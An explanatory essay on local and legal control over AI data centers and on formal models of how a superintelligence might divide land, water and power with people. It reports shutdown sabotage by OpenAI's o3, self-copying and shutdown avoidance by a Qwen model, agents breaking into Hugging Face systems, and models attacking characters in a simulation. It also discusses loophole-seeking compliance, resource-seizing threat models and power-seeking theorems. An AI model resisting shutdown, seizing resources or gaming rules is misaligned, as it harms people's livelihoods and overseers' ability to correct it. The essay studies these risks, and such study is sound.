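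The federal government has mostly favored construction. In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and to offer federal land for them, where local zoning has much less force. He has since claimed that communities that reject data centers will become "backwards and poor," FOX 2 Detroit reported. But local control has survived partly because the federal government has chosen not to remove it. When Trump ordered his staff in December 2025 to draft a law overriding many state rules on AI, he told them to spare state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

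Secrecy can make a vote useless by delaying opposition until after the important decisions. Non-disclosure agreements like Hankey's let officials negotiate for months without residents knowing. Public notice laws give residents some protection. In its list in FXBG Advance, the campaign group credits the public's right to know with ending a vast project in Prince William County, Virginia.

A developer can also build elsewhere instead of persuading the people in one place. Applied Digital avoided Fargo's fees by building just outside the city. Cities that compete for the same project may each accept terms that they would have refused together. Some refusals do stop construction altogether. Heatmap estimates that local opposition has led to the cancellation of projects worth more than $260 billion, though it is unclear from that total how much of the computing later went to another site.

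### Rules that put households first

A few laws already protect people's basic needs when power or water runs short. In February 2021, a winter storm left more than four million Texas homes and businesses without electricity, and the state later counted 246 deaths. Texas has since attracted many data centers, which could make the next shortage worse. Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, covers most new customers that draw at least 75 megawatts at one site and connect after 2025. Before they connect, they must have equipment that lets the utility cut their power during "firm load shed," when the grid operator orders utilities to disconnect customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing. If large customers have enough backup generation, the operator can also tell them to run it or reduce their demand when such an emergency is near.

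Switching off a one-gigawatt campus in an emergency could free enough power for roughly 200,000 Texas homes. The law ensures that utilities can disconnect a new campus without its owner's consent. However much electricity a data center buys in normal times, it doesn't gain the right to keep it in an emergency. The law exempts certain critical industrial and gas facilities, and it doesn't guarantee that every data center will lose power before any household does.

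Section 106 of California's Water Code sets a stronger priority on paper, declaring domestic use the highest use of water and irrigation the next highest, which puts industrial cooling below both. In practice the ranking works more as a heavily weighted consideration than as a binding rule. The state's water board must follow it as a guide when granting new rights, but during a drought the board mostly cuts off the newest rights first, with exceptions for health and safety. An almond grower with an older right can therefore keep drawing water after a town with a newer right has been cut off. Section 106.3 recognizes a human right to safe and affordable water, but it only requires state agencies to consider that right in their decisions.

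Section 354 comes much closer to a true constraint. When a local water supplier has declared a shortage, it must first set aside the water people need for domestic use, sanitation and fire protection, and only then can it ration the rest among other uses. A data center has no claim on the reserved water, even if it offers ten times the normal price.

But the law lets the supplier's governing body decide how much water people need, and officials whose budget depended on a data center might choose a low figure. The Texas rule likewise works only while the utility controls the switch and is willing to use it.

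### Who decides what the computers do

None of the 41 measures in November let residents decide what a data center would compute. Applied Digital leases its Harwood campus, and its planned customer is Oracle, which sells computing to other companies. Harwood residents could influence the rules for the building, but they have no say in whether its chips train a more capable AI, answer customers' questions or help look for new medicines. Managers at the companies involved decide that, partly through private contracts.

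In August 2025, OpenAI gave an unusually clear example of a company deciding who gets its computing. When demand for its new GPT-5 model exceeded its capacity, its chief executive, Sam Altman, published a list of priorities for the next couple of months. Paying ChatGPT users came first, followed by existing commitments to businesses that build on OpenAI's models, then better service for free users, and finally new business demand. The list didn't mention research or public uses. But the research institute Epoch AI estimated that research and development had taken around $5 billion of the roughly $7 billion OpenAI spent on compute in 2024, with the other $2 billion going to running models for users.

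Customers can influence the allocation by paying more, leaving or complaining. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, users who were attached to the older model protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. But their influence was fragile, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

Governments have more formal powers, though they rarely use them to decide what a company computes. The United States controls exports of advanced chips. In April 2025 it restricted sales of one Nvidia chip to China, and in July it agreed to license them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments on safety and governance from OpenAI before it restructured in October 2025. These powers affect who can own chips and how a company governs itself, but they don't give the public a fixed share of the company's computing.

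Public computing programs give researchers who can't afford commercial prices a stake in computing, on a small scale. The US National Science Foundation runs a pilot program that gives researchers time on government and donated computers. Britain opened a national AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, in Bristol in July 2025. It draws around 5 megawatts, about one two-hundredth of what OpenAI planned for its data center in Abilene, Texas. Officials and expert panels choose the projects, and a later government could close the programs.

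### If the developer were far more capable than the voters

Optimists can point out that the industry's wealth and expertise did not stop voters from restricting it. AI companies put millions of dollars into Ohio's political races, according to The New Republic, and Ohio voters still approved 21 restrictions, by FOX 2 Detroit's count. People can decide they don't want a building next door without understanding chips as well as a developer does. A superintelligence that respected local law would also have to accept their decision, even if it thought their reasons were poor.

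A developer far more capable than today's might seldom need to ask a town that would refuse. The United States has nearly 39,000 counties, cities and townships, while the IEA was tracking only 93 AI data centers worldwide. Even if 90% of those places banned data centers, almost 3,900 would remain, though many would lack suitable land or power. Applied Digital, relying on ordinary lawyers and executives, found a willing town next to a reluctant one. A far more capable developer could study every council at once, work out which would accept the smallest offer, and make that offer before opponents organized.

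Proposals would also be harder to scrutinize. The independent review that Harwood rejected would work only if the reviewer could understand the proposal and find its flaws. If a superintelligence designed the project, perhaps no human engineer could do that, and the town would need help from another AI it had reason to trust. Campaigning would be lopsided too. Swartz said the chamber of commerce matched every mailer his group sent, and a superintelligence could write a different, well-researched appeal to each of Harwood's 430 voters.

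If its demand for land kept growing, however, it would eventually run out of willing towns, and refusals would start to limit the total amount of computing. The 2026 votes have not shown whether people would keep their say under those conditions. Developers who lost could still build in another county, so they had little reason to defy a result and governments had little reason to overturn it. A ban that blocked the last good site would put far more pressure on the state legislature and the officials enforcing it.

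## Human preferences as a constraint and as one input among many

If a superintelligence divided up land and electricity itself, what people got would depend on its objective, the quantity it tries to maximize. A small model is enough to compare the possibilities. It has one unit of a resource that both people and computers can use, such as land or electricity. People get a fraction h, and the machine gets the remaining 1 − h. The machine turns each unit it gets into k units of output. Its objective can leave people's wishes out, weigh them against output, or count output only after people have received a guaranteed share.

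### An objective that leaves people out

If the objective is output alone, k(1 − h), every acre people keep lowers output, so the best value of h is zero whether k is 2 or 10,000. A machine with this objective could take everything without ill will, because satisfying people's preferences adds nothing to its score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a more general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person cares about several features of the world, called attributes, and always prefers more of each, but scarcity forces trade-offs between them. The person can change the world only through a robot, and gives it an objective that covers only some of the attributes, because nobody can write down everything people care about. The robot then keeps changing the world to increase that objective. According to their Theorem 1, if the world settles into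 a final state, every attribute missing from the objective will be at its lowest possible level.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot's objective includes computing but omits farmland, and some farmland is left in the final state. The robot could score higher by converting a little of that farmland and using the freed resources for more computing, so the state was not final. Therefore, no farmland can be left in the final state.

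Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The objective includes only revenue and engagement, because the other two are harder to measure. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, so the designer would do best with 5 of each, a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, the recommender will end up with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, a total of 14.1. In their simulation, the designer's utility rose at first, then leveled off and fell, so early results from an incomplete objective can look encouraging.

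The theorem assumes that every attribute competes for resources, so having less of one always makes room for more of another. It also assumes that the objective keeps rising with more of whatever it includes. A robot that wanted only ten data centers would violate this assumption, because it would stop at ten. Finally, the robot must reach the best state available to it, with one fixed objective that nobody revises. A superintelligence might meet that last condition if it could prevent people from changing its goals. But even if every assumption held, the theorem doesn't establish how long the farmland would last, which could be a day or a thousand years.

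Theorem 1 also leaves open whether the person ends up worse off, since the lowest level of some attribute may be tolerable. Suppose that every sufficiently extreme state of the world is either impossible or terrible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem shows that the robot will then eventually push the person's utility below any given level, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

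Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that this proviso matters a great deal. In one of Neth's examples, a person values happiness and beauty equally, but a robot pursues only happiness. The robot starts with 2 units of each and ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, which is slightly better overall. The result is no worse because beauty cannot fall below zero. If the same robot starts with 3 units of each, the person's total falls from 6 to about 4.25.

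Neth proposes a simpler condition, that some attribute omitted from the robot's objective is above its minimum today and that any world in which it fell to its minimum would be worse than today's, whatever else improved. If so, a robot that pursues its incomplete objective to the end must leave the person worse off. Habitat clearly meets this condition, because people have food and breathable air now and no amount of computing would make up for having neither.

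Designers who try to include people's wishes might also leave them out by accident. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies systems that learn goals from people's choices. People pay for data centers for what they expect the computing to do for them, but a system that watched them might infer that they want data centers for their own sake.

Marklund and colleagues give an example with an ordinary state worth nothing, an undesirable means worth −1, and a very valuable end that the system can reach only through the means. Suppose the end is worth 1,000, and after each visit to it the system spends an average of 100 steps in the ordinary state before it can try again. Repeating this loop earns about 9.8 per step. Now suppose the learned objective wrongly values the means at 50. Staying in the means forever then scores 50 per step, against about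 10.3 for the loop, so the system stays there, and the people who wanted the end get −1 at every step. Marklund and colleagues proved this only for their three-state example, though they expect similar failures in more realistic settings. A superintelligence with this fault might keep building data centers that benefit no one.

### Weighing people against output

An objective that also includes people could be k(1 − h) + ln h, where h is people's share of the resources. The natural logarithm, ln h, rises more and more slowly as h grows. Going from 1% of the resources to 2% adds as much to this term as going from 25% to 50%, so losing a few fields lowers it a lot if they are people's last and hardly at all if people have many.

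The machine does best to divide the land so that a little more would be worth the same to people as to the machine. An extra unit is worth k to the machine and 1/h to people, where h is people's share, so the two are equal when h = 1/k. People get half when k is 2, 1% when k is 100 and 0.01% when k is 10,000. Their share shrinks because the other use of their land keeps improving, even though the weight on their wishes stays the same. In the same way, the family with no rule about rent gave up its flat when a better investment came along.

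Giving people more weight only delays the decline in their share. If their term counts 100 times as much, their share becomes 100/k, which is back to 1% once k reaches 10,000.

The outcome for people is very different if extra output is also worth less the more of it there is. With the objective ln(k(1 − h)) + ln h, people get half the resources whatever k is. The first term equals ln k + ln(1 − h), so the machine's productivity adds ln k however the resources are divided and doesn't affect which division is best.

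| What the machine maximizes | People's share at k = 2 | At k = 100 | At k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output only: k(1 − h) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Output plus a logarithm for people: k(1 − h) + ln h | 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Square roots on both sides: √(k(1 − h)) + √h | 33% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Logarithms on both sides: ln(k(1 − h)) + ln h | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Negative reciprocals on both sides: −1/(k(1 − h)) − 1/h | 59% | 91% | 99% |
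| Output plus a logarithm for people, with h at least 0.2 | 50% | 20% | 20% |

Which of these cases applies depends on how quickly the machine runs out of good uses for more resources. Square roots have diminishing returns but still leave people with almost nothing at k = 10,000. With negative reciprocals, the value of extra output falls so fast that a very productive machine achieves nearly all of its goals with 1% of the resources, and people gain from its productivity. A system whose goal was to prove one particular theorem might behave like this, while one whose goal was to be as capable as possible would be closer to the top of the table.

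A machine with several goals will eventually divide resources much as its most resource-intensive goal requires. Logarithms on both sides protect people at any k, but adding a term for a thousandth of plain output, 0.001k(1 − h), weakens that protection as k grows. People still get 49% at k = 100, but only 9% at k = 10,000 and 0.1% at k = 1,000,000. Tests on a weaker system could easily miss such a small term.

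Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, showed that an AI system can value everything people care about and still produce a bad outcome for them. They modeled developers who check a system's values before releasing it. In one version, the check guarantees that the system values every attribute people value, which rules out the omissions behind Theorem 1. The system may still trade attributes off against each other at the wrong rate. The outcome can then be as bad for people as the worst efficient state, meaning the worst state in which getting more of one thing always requires giving up some of another. In their example, a restaurant's AI values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, yet it might sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Dividing a single unit between people and a machine is an extreme case,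 because every division is efficient, including one that leaves people next to nothing.

Cross and colleagues also considered checks that allow some disagreement between the system and people. For example, an AI that controls two railway switches might agree with people about three of the four settings but prefer the fourth, which makes two trains collide. In a world that can vary continuously, some objective will always pass the check and still lead to the worst possible outcome, however little disagreement the check allows. But they proved only that such objectives exist, and they expect the most natural objectives that pass a strict check to be well aligned, which is a good reason not to treat their result as a forecast. The 1/k share is more worrying because it follows from an objective that looks ordinary.

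### A guaranteed share

Suppose instead that people must get at least a fifth of the resources, and the machine maximizes k(1 − h) + ln h subject to that rule. The rule makes no difference until k reaches 5, because people would get at least a fifth anyway. After that, their share stays at a fifth however productive the machine becomes.

The rule's shadow price, which is how much the objective would gain per unit of land if the rule were slightly weaker, rises with k. At h = 0.2, moving a little land from people to the machine adds k per unit to the objective and subtracts 1/0.2, or 5, so the shadow price is k − 5. It is 95 at k = 100 and 9,995 at k = 10,000. Abolishing the rule would raise the objective by about 16 at k = 100 and about 1,991 at k = 10,000.

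A machine that truly treated the rule as a constraint would not break it to obtain these gains. But the gains could motivate others to change the rule, such as the machine's owners, a legislature or the engineers who train its successor. Fixed penalties would also stop working as k grows. A fine of 500 units of output far exceeds the gain from abolishing the rule at k = 100, but it is only a quarter of the gain at k = 10,000. A percentage penalty would hold up better, because abolishing the rule would improve the objective by about 20% at k = 100 and 25% at k = 10,000.

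Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyzed a stricter constraint, under which the robot must leave unchanged every attribute its objective omits. Any gain in its objective is then a gain for the person too, because nothing else has changed. But they expected it to remain difficult for the robot to avoid affecting a large and partly unknown set of things. Neth adds that people often omit attributes because they can't measure them, so they would also struggle to check that the robot had left those attributes unchanged.

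Regularly revising the objective could also help. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, this works if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't obstruct the revisions. Designs that put human control first aim to meet the last condition. If the robot might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, only switching it off immediately is safe in the worst case.

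### Keeping to the letter of the rule

An optimizer will satisfy a constraint in whatever way reduces its objective least. The more its objective would improve if the constraint were slightly relaxed, the more it gains by finding a less restrictive way to comply.

If a rule reserved a fifth of the world's land for people but counted only area, the machine could get around it. A fifth is about 30 million square kilometers, and Antarctica and the Sahara together cover about 23 million, so the machine could fill most of people's share with ice and sand and take nearly all the farmland. Volkswagen got around American limits on diesel emissions in a similar way. Its software recognized official tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

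A machine could achieve the same thing without any false readings by redefining terms. If digital copies of people counted as people, it could fill the reserved fifth with computers that ran them, and the rule would not protect anyone who needs food. A rule that people must be satisfied with their share has a different loophole, because persuading them to want less could be easier than giving them more.

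Whoever controls the threshold can also lower it. The 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie reserved land for the Sioux that included the Black Hills, now mostly in South Dakota, and required three quarters of the adult men to sign any later cession. An army expedition reported gold there in 1874, and in 1877 Congress took the hills under an agreement that only about a tenth of the men had signed. The Supreme Court upheld an award of compensation in 1980, but the Sioux did not get the land back. The gold had given the United States more to gain from relaxing the treaty's constraint, and the Sioux could not stop it from doing so.

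### Rights as limits and rights as goals

Robert Nozick drew a similar distinction about rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Respect for rights can be a goal, which means trying to minimize the total number of violations. A sheriff with this goal might frame an innocent man to prevent a riot in which a mob would kill five people. Rights can also be side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal. Under this view, the sheriff may not frame the man, even to prevent worse violations by other people. Nozick favored side constraints because people live separate lives. The framed man gets nothing from the benefit to the other five, and no larger being exists that suffers his loss and enjoys their gain.

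A superintelligence that treated people's land rights as a goal could seize one region to prevent a rival from seizing two, but one that treated them as side constraints, in Nozick's sense, could not. Side constraints restrict how a machine behaves but don't guarantee people any particular share of land or computing. A machine could respect them and still end up with 99% of the land by buying each field from willing sellers. Nozick did add that nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like, because others would be worse off than if it had remained free for all to use. That limit would matter a great deal to people who were running out of habitable land.

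Critics find absolute constraints implausible when the stakes are extreme. Suppose an asteroid is approaching and the only suitable launch site for a rocket to deflect it is in people's reserved fifth. A machine that could never use that land would have to let everyone die, including the people living there. Nozick left open whether people may violate side constraints to avert what he called "catastrophic moral horror." Absolute constraints are also hard to apply to risk, because almost any construction project has some tiny chance of poisoning somebody's well. A rule that forbade every such chance would forbid nearly everything, and a rule that allowed small chances would have to set a limit on how likely the harm could be.

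Many philosophers therefore accept constraints that may be broken when enough is at stake. This is sensible for humans, who rarely face such stakes, but it could be dangerous in a machine whose productivity keeps growing. If the machine could break the rule whenever doing so would gain more than 1,000 units, people would keep their fifth at k = 100 and lose it by k = 10,000. A safer exception would depend only on what the protected people stand to lose. The machine could then use their land to stop the asteroid but not to increase its output, however large the increase. Somebody would still have to judge what counted as an emergency, and a machine that made this judgment could abuse it.

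Nozick also asked whether beings far superior to us might be entitled to use us the way many people think we may use animals. His question is more pressing if the machines have lives that can go well or badly.

### A machine that adds up everyone's welfare

A benevolent superintelligence might want to maximize total welfare, counting that of digital minds as well as people. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that digital minds could become "super-beneficiaries," which are superhumanly good at turning resources into well-being. Some might also be "super-patients," whose interests count for more because they have a higher moral status than people. That idea is more controversial, because some philosophers think nothing can have a higher status than a human being.

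Digital minds could get more than humans from the same resources. They might need less energy to stay alive. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy one person needs for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Software is also easy to copy, so their numbers could grow until hardware ran out. They might feel more pleasure too. Human pain may have evolved to be more intense than pleasure because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Engineers could design digital minds without that imbalance.

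Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than people. The extra speed adds less to the total than it seems to, because running a mind twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware, at least at first. But it would let one existing mind benefit from far more resources than any person could use.

If welfare is the machine's output, all these advantages raise k, and a machine that counts people's welfare fairly could still leave them with little or nothing. Suppose k is 120 and welfare rises in proportion to resources for both people and digital minds. Every transfer from people to digital minds then increases total welfare, so the division that maximizes it leaves people with nothing. If people's welfare instead rises with the logarithm of their resources, they keep about 0.8%.

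The problem remains if we reject this kind of sum. Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could have stronger claims to public aid and natural resources even if nobody violated anyone's rights. If income were split equally among 8 billion people and 8 trillion digital minds, people would together receive about 0.1% of it, and more copying would reduce that share. Giving priority to the worst off might not help people either, because companies might routinely delete digital minds and replace them with newer versions. A mind that could have lived for centuries but got a week would have a strong claim to more.

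Shulman and Bostrom suggest giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and people 0.01%, as a compromise between giving everything to one group or the other. Someone who wants the greatest total welfare should find this about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that ordinary people might find it more than 90% as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. David Mathers's *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* also lists massive economic growth among the effects of digital minds.

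The compromise would be generous or disastrous depending on what the 0.01% is a share of. 0.01% of the Sun's output is more than 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, while 0.01% of the Earth's land is about 15,000 square kilometers, or less than two square meters for each person alive today. So the agreement would have to protect habitat specifically. It would also have to work as a constraint, because a machine that kept weighing welfare would reach 0.01% at k = 10,000 and keep reducing people's share as k grew.

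One way to protect people while still counting only welfare is to treat humanity and digital minds as two groups, and to give extra welfare less value the more of it a group already has. The result depends on how quickly that value falls. If each group's welfare is valued by its logarithm, humanity gets half of the resources. If it is valued by its square root, humanity gets 0.01% at k = 10,000. The result also depends on what counts as a group. If 99 kinds of digital mind each counted as a separate group, humanity would get only 1% even with logarithms.

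Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two claims. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual who gets more well-being from resources than any human could, but one of their reasons for expecting super-beneficiaries is that digital minds will greatly outnumber people. A large population doesn't make any of its members better at using resources. The distinction is irrelevant if a machine simply adds up welfare, but it matters a lot to anyone who thinks that many small benefits to different individuals can't outweigh one person's need for food. On that view, large numbers of digital minds would not justify displacing anyone, though a single mind with much greater needs still might.

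People could also avoid some of these claims by not creating the minds that would have them. Many philosophers think we owe nothing to beings who will never exist, and Shulman and Bostrom call for planning what kinds of digital minds to create. People would lose this option once such minds existed, and a machine maximizing total welfare would have a reason to create them.

The most basic doubt is whether machines can have welfare. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious, which nobody has established. In the weighing model, doubt alone does little to protect people's share. If there is a 1% chance that digital minds have welfare and k is 10,000, the expected gain is still 100 per unit, so people get 1%. They would keep at least a fifth only if the chance were 0.05% or less. The digital minds might also suffer, in which case creating more of them would reduce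 total welfare.

But a machine that took these doubts seriously would have a good reason to wait. If it gave people's land to minds that turned out to feel nothing, it would have destroyed nearly all the welfare in the world, and it might be unable to bring the people back. It could instead leave people where they were while it investigated, and still give digital minds more resources later.

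## Whether a superintelligence would take or spare what people live on

How much land a superintelligence left to people would depend on its goals, and nobody knows what those would be. Some researchers find little reassurance in this uncertainty, because an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to take resources. Others think people need so little that an AI that cared about them even slightly would leave them enough to live on.

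### Why different goals lead to the same means

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that highly capable AI systems would by default protect themselves, preserve their goals and gather resources. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined this into the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, which he called instrumental convergence. His usual example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would need metal, energy and factories, and it couldn't make paperclips if someone switched it off.

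More admirable goals can have the same effect. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) cites the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's speculation that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, might turn the Earth into supercomputers to search for a proof. An AI directed to cure cancer might cover the countryside with robotic laboratories.

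The argument applies most clearly to an insatiable goal, meaning one that more resources can always advance. The goal of making as many paperclips as possible is insatiable. Even the goal of making a hundred could be insatiable if the AI wanted to be as certain as possible that it had succeeded, because it could keep building cameras to count them. The goal of being as capable as possible would also be insatiable, since more computers would nearly always let an AI do more.

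Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that people might not foresee how a superintelligence would get hold of energy and land, but could still expect it to get them. They are responding to critics who object that nobody can predict what a much smarter system will do. They compare this to chess, where a beginner playing against a strong program can't predict its next move but can predict very confidently that the program will win.

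### When an AI would leave a region alone

Benson-Tilsen and Soares then turned the argument into a mathematical model, which divides a universe into regions. At every step, the AI picks an action for each region. Actions can use up resources or produce them, and the AI can use resources gained in one region in any other. It scores the final state of each region, adds up the scores, and follows the plan with the highest total.

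Suppose people live in a region that contributes the same amount to the AI's score whatever happens to it. The AI is indifferent to the region and has nothing against the people there, but it would still benefit from extracting anything it could use elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a course of action a cheap lunch if it never leaves the AI with less than it put in and at some point yields something new. They compare this to building solar panels, which eventually return more energy than it took to make them. If a cheap lunch in the people's region would supply the resources for a plan that scores higher in the other regions than any plan that takes nothing from the people's region, then every optimal plan takes resources from the people's region. This is because the people's region adds the same amount to the AI's total score either way, so the AI can always do better by taking something.

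Another theorem allows the AI to care about the region a little. Let Δ be the most that the region's state can change the AI's total. If the plan elsewhere scores more than *u* + Δ, every optimal plan still takes resources from people. Suppose the AI can score 100 without the people's valley and 103 with energy from it. If the valley's state can change the AI's total by at most 2 points, the AI will take some of that energy. If it can change the total by up to 5, the theorem doesn't apply, and the AI may or may not leave the valley alone.

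The physicist Frank Tipler has claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful AI systems would leave people alone. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, however, abundance elsewhere doesn't protect people. An AI can mine the asteroids and also take a valley where people live, as long as the valley yields more resources than exploiting it uses up. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think the Earth's surface would probably meet this condition. An average square meter of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living things on it hold around 100 million joules of chemical energy. Burning them would therefore provide a small, one-time gain, equal to about ten days of sunlight, but the AI could have that energy immediately.

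They also built a toy example called the Bit Universe, in which every region is a row of bits, each 0 or 1. The AI can burn a bit, which destroys it and releases one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit to flip another bit. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, and it gives some regions more weight than others. If it gives the people's region no weight, it burns every bit there, or all but one, as long as there are enough 0s to flip elsewhere.

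An AI that cares about the region may still change it in ways the people there don't want. Suppose they want their row of bits to read 0110. An AI that values the region highly but wants the row to read 1111 will use energy from elsewhere to change it.

The general theorems are weaker than the toy example. Any action that yields something new counts as taking resources, so an AI that pumped one barrel of oil from the valley and left would satisfy them. The model also assumes, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge, that the AI can work out the best possible plan and is separate from the world it acts on. Because the AI scores only how things end up, it can't have a rule against seizing land as such. The theorems therefore have little bearing on an AI that treats people's land as a constraint rather than as an input to be weighed.

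### Whether most goals favor taking more

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a related result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). As a simple example, an AI might have one button that switches it off and another that lets it choose among three other outcomes. There are 24 ways to rank the four outcomes from best to worst, and being switched off comes first in only 6 of them, so the AI's best choice is to stay on in three quarters of the rankings. The paper shows that, in a broad class of environments, most goals favor one choice over another when it leads to a set of options containing several copies of what the other offers.

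The 2021 result does not prove that real AI systems will seek power. It counts every shuffled version of a goal equally, whereas training produces some goals much more often than others. It also concerns optimal policies, meaning perfect ways of pursuing a goal, and a trained system may be far from perfect. Turner and Tadepalli relaxed that condition in 2022, but Turner has since objected to using the original theorem to forecast what training will produce. Keeping options open also isn't the same as taking other people's, since the AI with two buttons only has to stay on to keep its own.

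Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, criticizes this whole family of results. He separates the claim that power would help an agent achieve most goals from the claim that most agents will therefore pursue it. For example, most people's plans would go better if they had their neighbor's savings, yet few people try to steal them. Defenders of the second claim can answer that people hold back because they fear the police or care about the neighbor. A superintelligence might have neither reason, but showing that would take separate evidence about its circumstances and goals.

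In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asked what a perfectly rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random. He found that it would lean toward choices that leave less to chance or give it more options later, and toward keeping its desires as they are. He found no general tendency to acquire resources, and concluded that his results support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe weakly at best. Some of the tendencies he did find conflict. Seizing a power station, for example, might give the agent more options but would make the future harder to predict. Gallow said he had no idea which tendency would be stronger in a particular case.

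A common reply is that Gallow spreads his probabilities over the wrong desires. If an agent's desires concern how the world ends up, and it has many decisions still to make, then getting more control early should help satisfy nearly all of them. Gallow has reasonably asked his critics which probabilities they would use instead. But random desires are a poor guide to a commercial AI, because companies train these systems to do long and difficult jobs, and more computing, money and access help with most such jobs.

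Christian Tarsney takes a position between these in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it often predicts little, because we may not be able to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. A dam gives more power to an agent that needs electricity, and a port to one that needs ships. The claim predicts more about an agent with a good chance of getting nearly absolute power, as a superintelligence might have, since that power would include both the dam and the port.

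*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes only the claim that a rational agent will preserve its goals. It argues that an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has, because it no longer has that one. If this is right, people might find it easier to correct a superintelligence, but until they did, it would still have the same reasons to acquire resources.

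How much an AI wants power also matters. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a country can seek power without wiping out all its rivals, partly because it may care at least modestly about the people who live there. An AI could likewise want more land, but not enough to kill people for it.

### Resource-seeking in current models

Few experiments have directly tested whether AI models take resources from others. In one, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had language models control characters in a simulated world. The characters used up energy, died when they ran out, and could gather food, share it, reproduce or attack one another. The researchers didn't tell them to survive. They often shared when food was plentiful, but when it was extremely scarce, the strongest models attacked in more than 80% of cases. The share of characters that followed an instruction to fetch treasure fell from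 100% to 33% when the route crossed a deadly zone. The attacks don't show that the models had a goal of getting food, because they may have been imitating the many stories and games in which starving characters fight.

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave models a series of math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the program in 7 of 100. Researchers at Google DeepMind then made clear that the shutdown took priority over the math problems, and the sabotage stopped. In many of the original runs, o3 may have sabotaged the program only because it prioritized finishing the problems.

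Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, also found that a model's behavior depended heavily on the prompt's wording. He gave Alibaba's Qwen3-30B scenarios in which it could avoid shutdown, copy itself or pursue similar aims. It did so in 82% of them when a short addition to the prompt encouraged this behavior, and in 3% when the addition discouraged it.

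This kind of overreach also happens outside simulations. In July 2026, AI agents taking part in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

All this is very weak evidence about a superintelligence. A single sentence can reverse how current models behave, and developers may train later systems differently. Good behavior would also prove little, because no current model has had a realistic chance to take the world's farmland. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, similarly argues that we don't know whether an unambitious friend would turn down the universe, because nobody has ever offered it to him.

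### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

Yudkowsky (2024) argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that people would not be safe just because the solar system has plenty of energy for everyone. He imagines superintelligences that surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). For life on Earth to survive, they would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach the planet.

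The gap would be tiny. Earth has a radius *r* of about 6,400 kilometers and is a distance *d* of about 150 million kilometers from the Sun, so it intercepts *r*²/(4*d*²) of the Sun's light, or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is less than half a billionth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with $170 billion, for $77, which he could easily afford but won't send to a stranger merely because he is rich.

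Commenters on the essay pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, more than a million times the $77. Yudkowsky answers that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen. If he gave $77 to every possible cause, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion. One commenter offered a more sympathetic comparison, in which Arnault takes over a company that earns $77 a year and makes it worth billions, and the founder asks to keep the $77 so as not to starve. Arnault would probably agree because he cares about whether people starve, but Yudkowsky's point is that being very rich doesn't make someone care about that.

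If an AI did care about people, it could feed them with a small share of the solar system's energy. A human body uses about 100 watts, so 8 billion people use about 800 gigawatts. Even if crops captured only 1% of the sunlight that fell on them, growing people's food would take about 80 terawatts of sunlight, less than a thousandth of what reaches the Earth.

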